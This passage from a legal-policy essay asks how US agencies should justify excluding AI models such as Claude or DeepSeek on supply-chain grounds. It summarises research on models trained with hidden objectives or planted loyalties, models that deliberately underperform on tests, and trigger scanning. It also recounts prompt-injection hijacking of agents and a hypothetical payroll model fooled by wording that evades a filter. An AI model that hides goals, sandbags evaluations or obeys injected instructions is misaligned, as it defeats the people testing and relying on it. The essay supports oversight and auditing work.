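### What testing can and cannot find

Judge Lin asked why the Pentagon's testing would miss a harmful change to Claude. The Pentagon could have found much of the answer in published research.

What testers can discover about a model depends heavily on their access to it. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the systems that score a model's answers. Four teams then investigated it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The testing that Anthropic described on classified networks also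 relied on prompts.

"AuditBench" (2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained not to admit it. The investigator's success varied widely depending on the method used to plant the behavior. It did better with tools that generated varied prompts than with tools for examining the model's internal workings. Access to the weights may therefore help only investigators who know how to use it.

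A model might also deliberately underperform on tests. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported on an exercise in which one team built models that did this on some tests and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably tell these models from ordinary ones. A little extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it also raised the scores of some ordinary models, which would have been wrongly flagged as a result.

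In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that checks open-weight models for signs of a planted trigger in their weights. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it could miss subtler behavior.

These studies support the government's claim that testing could miss a doctored version of Claude. Anthropic wrote some of them, so it can hardly argue that testing is certain to catch one. But officials still need a reason to suspect one company more than its rivals, and they should state what their own tests found.

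An agency should be equally candid when its investigation is unfinished. Emil Michael told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was still assessing whether Anthropic's models "may contain technical exploits," as four technology trade associations pointed out in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). An agency may act before it finishes investigating, but it should admit that it has found nothing yet and set a date to reconsider its decision.

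### How the risk compares and how far the finding reaches

The government can answer Judge Lin's objection that every advanced model is a black box by comparing a model with its rivals. It has already made such comparisons. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against American ones. The center tried to hijack AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) by hiding malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models.

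Two months later, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 percent of ordinary cases, but in about 27 percent when the prompt mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental effect of political training, not a deliberate trap. An agency could still rely on such a result, because flawed code does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it.

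Officials also need to define what they are banning. The trade associations wrote that companies use Claude to write code throughout their products and often can't tell afterward which lines it wrote, so a contractor had to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" The associations also argued that Section 4713 allows an exclusion only for one procurement or a class of procurements, while the Pentagon's exclusion covered all of Anthropic's products and all Pentagon purchases. A useful finding would separately address the model, products that contain it, and code written with its help.

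An adequate explanation would also give reasons for any exceptions. The brief cites an April news report that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the exclusion. There may have been a good reason, such as a mission no other model could perform, but unexplained exceptions make the danger look less serious.

### A payroll system with a foreign model

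Suppose an invented agency, the National Seed Office, pays 6,000 employees. Its American contractor uses Lindra, an open-weight model from a laboratory in a hostile country, to process requests such as changes of bank account. The contractor runs a downloaded copy on the office's own servers, with no outside connection. The office decides to ban it. This version would be deficient:

> A foreign adversary can influence the laboratory that developed Lindra. Using Lindra in the payroll system could expose employees' personal data or disrupt payments. This risk is unacceptable, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

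The sentence about personal data is misleading because the laboratory has no connection to the copy. The rest would apply to any model from the same country, so a judge could not tell whether anyone had examined Lindra.

An adequate public version might read:

> The Office will remove Lindra 2, and any model derived from it, from the payroll system within 45 days. This finding does not cover other uses of Lindra. The laboratory cannot read the Office's data, change its copy of Lindra or shut it off. The Office is concerned about what the model learned before its release. Between March 3 and March 14, a testing team from another department, which has no role in the payroll contract, gave Lindra and two rival models the same 20,000 invented requests. Lindra approved 212 bank account changes that lacked the required second signature. The rivals approved 9 and 14. Most of Lindra's errors followed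 one kind of wording. The Office does not know whether someone planted this behavior, and its decision does not depend on the answer. Keeping the present version would not help, because it already has the fault. Further training might hide the fault without removing it. Clerks could check every change, but that would cost more than the system saves. On March 20 the Office sent these results to the contractor and the laboratory. The contractor proposed a filter to block the wording, but the testers defeated it by rephrasing the requests. A classified annex supports this finding, but the Office would make the same decision without it. The finding expires in 18 months unless the Office renews it.

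The annex could contain an intelligence report on the laboratory's ties to a foreign spy service, along with the source and any analyst's disagreement. The exact wording that fools Lindra should also stay secret while the model is in use, since a thief could use it to redirect salaries. If that wording does not qualify for classification or another legal protection, the office could ask the court for an order limiting who sees it. The office should not use the annex to hide an embarrassing fact, such as its failure to test Lindra before installing it.

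The case is harder if the tests find nothing and the office's only evidence is a secret report that a foreign service placed an engineer on Lindra's training team. The office should then say in the public version that the tests found nothing, that such tests can miss planted behavior, and that the decision rests on classified information about the model's training. The contractor could not answer that very well, but it would know what the dispute was about, and the judge would know what to look for in the annex.

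### Proposals to require better reasons

The most detailed proposal of 2026 was a rewrite of Section 3252 by Representative George Whitesides of California. It was part of a package of amendments to the annual defense bill that was before the House Armed Services Committee (2026) on June 4. The written determination would have to include the facts and evidence behind it, the options officials considered, and why those options would not work. Before excluding a domestic supplier, the Pentagon would have to give it notice, 30 days to respond, and an unclassified summary detailed enough to answer. Secret details could go to Congress in an annex.

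Whitesides also proposed limiting the reasons for which the Pentagon could exclude a supplier. It could not exclude a domestic supplier for refusing to waive a contract term or accept terms that an official proposed. That rule would probably have protected Anthropic more than any duty to explain. Officials could still act on evidence of sabotage, but if there was a contract dispute at the same time, they might find it hard to show that they were not reacting to it.

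The proposal leaves Section 4713 unchanged, so an official who disliked the new limits could probably use that law instead, as the Pentagon did successfully against Anthropic. It also keeps the bar on court review in Section 3252(c). It protects domestic suppliers and any entity that the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency has not found to be under foreign control. Read literally, the second group could include a foreign laboratory the agency has never reviewed, which Whitesides presumably did not intend.

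By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A change to Section 3252 can become law only if it is in the text that both chambers accept.

**Emergency orders.** Under the Whitesides amendment, the Pentagon could act at once against an imminent threat if it notified Congress and the supplier within three days. But the order would not lapse if officials missed the deadline. Under ordinary contracting rules, an agency may suspend a contractor during an investigation, but the suspension generally ends if the government has not begun legal proceedings within 12 months, or 18 with an extension. A supply chain order could similarly expire after 60 days unless the agency had published its full reasons.

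If a finding expires, a dangerous product might return because an overworked office missed a date. The agency could avoid this by continuing not to buy or use the product, which it may do without a finding. Deadlines matter more for orders that reach beyond the government. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. All of the model's users would lose it, and the company could not replace them by finding another government customer.

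Officials could date each document when they finish it and list what the decision-maker read. This takes almost no effort if they do it as they go. Boilerplate is a greater danger than the added work, because agencies learn which phrases courts accept and repeat them. Test results and comparisons are harder to copy from one finding to the next, so requiring them would do more to prevent boilerplate than requiring longer explanations.

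**An independent assessor.** The Anthropic case shows why the contract negotiator should not write the risk assessment. A draft bill from the Office of Rep. Timmons (2026) would require, where feasible, that officials on an interagency council have expertise in supply chain risk, acquisitions, law or information technology. Qualified people are scarce, and the negotiator may know the product best, but he could give his evidence to an assessor who would draw the conclusion.

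Britain used an outside assessor for the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The company paid for a center that examined its products, and a board led by British cybersecurity officials published yearly reports. In 2019 the board reported serious engineering defects and said it could offer only limited assurance about the equipment. The officials added that they did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. The public could read a strong technical case against a foreign supplier without the board having to reveal an intelligence source.

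An adequate explanation would contain a public summary and a secret annex. The US Commerce Department did something similar when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from the American market in June 2024. It sent Kaspersky an initial decision, read the company's response, and published an explanation of why the measures Kaspersky offered would not remove the risk, while keeping some of the evidence secret.

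The office in the payroll example publishes the kind of error but withholds the wording that causes it, which limits what an adversary can learn. But a duty to publish may lead officials to move more of their reasoning into the annex. In "Secret Reason-Giving" (2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks argued that writing reasons down improves decisions even when outsiders never read them, because officials have to test their arguments on colleagues. This is a good reason to write the annex carefully, but it does little to help the supplier.

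Reports to Congress let members read secret reasons without a lawsuit, but committees are busy and may not follow up, as happened with Hegseth's notices. The Whitesides amendment would also require the Pentagon to certify that it was not punishing a supplier over contract terms. An official might sign a false certification, but it would be useful evidence in court.

An adequate explanation would state when the finding expires. Debarment, a ban on a contractor for misconduct, generally lasts no more than three years. Section 4713 already requires agency heads to review their determinations every year, but an exclusion continues unless someone changes it. AI models change much faster than most products, so a finding about one version may be out of date within months. Renewal takes staff time, and a hostile supplier might wait for the finding to expire. Officials could reduce both problems by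 renewing a finding with a short statement when neither the supplier nor the evidence has changed.

Clearer findings would also help judges with little technical training. A judge may not be able to evaluate a method for scanning model weights, but she can see whether officials tested the rival models and whether the testers worked for the negotiator.

Some legislators want less review instead. Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Aims to Block Legal Challenges to DOD Chinese Military Company Listings* (2025) reports that Senator Rick Scott introduced a bill to exempt the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies from court review, arguing that companies sue to delay their listings. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Supply Chain Integrity Act of 2025* (2025), introduced that November, would exempt the list from the APA. The argument about delay is weaker than it sounds, because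 Hesai and DJI stayed on the list while they sued. An amendment by Representative Elise Stefanik, in the same House package as Whitesides's, would refer listed companies to an interagency council that can recommend excluding them from the whole government. Together, such changes could let a two-sentence justification like Baidu's lead to a much wider ban, with less chance for a court to test it.

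### Leaving the decision to Congress and contracting officials

Thayer argues that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people," not to "profit-seeking corporations." People who share that view can reasonably doubt that better memos for judges are the right goal. Congress could make the major exclusions itself, as it did with Kaspersky in 2017 and TikTok in 2024. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Seeks to Bolster Supply Chain Security for Federal Agencies* (2024) describes a bill that would have given Congress a direct role in naming companies of concern and ordering their exclusion.

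Legislators hold public votes and hearings, and they can consider foreign policy more openly than a contracting office. But the Chenery rule does not apply to Congress, and a company has no general right to respond before a vote. Congress also moves too slowly to keep up with new models released every few weeks.

Contracting officials can avoid many of these disputes by setting their requirements in advance. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering tampering, supply chain risks and data theft, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. The act also calls for standards on performance and how developers document their work, according to Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*. The Pentagon could make every bidder let government testers inspect the weights, disclose what its model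 will refuse to do, and deliver each update for testing. A company that declined would lose the contract without an official finding that it was dangerous.

Contract negotiation is the better way to settle a disagreement over "all lawful uses." An industry group quoted in NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry* wrote in March that contract disputes belong in negotiation and that emergency powers "exist for genuine emergencies." But a supplier secretly working for a foreign government would probably accept every requirement in the contract. To exclude that supplier, the government may still need a security finding, and the evidence for it may be mostly secret.
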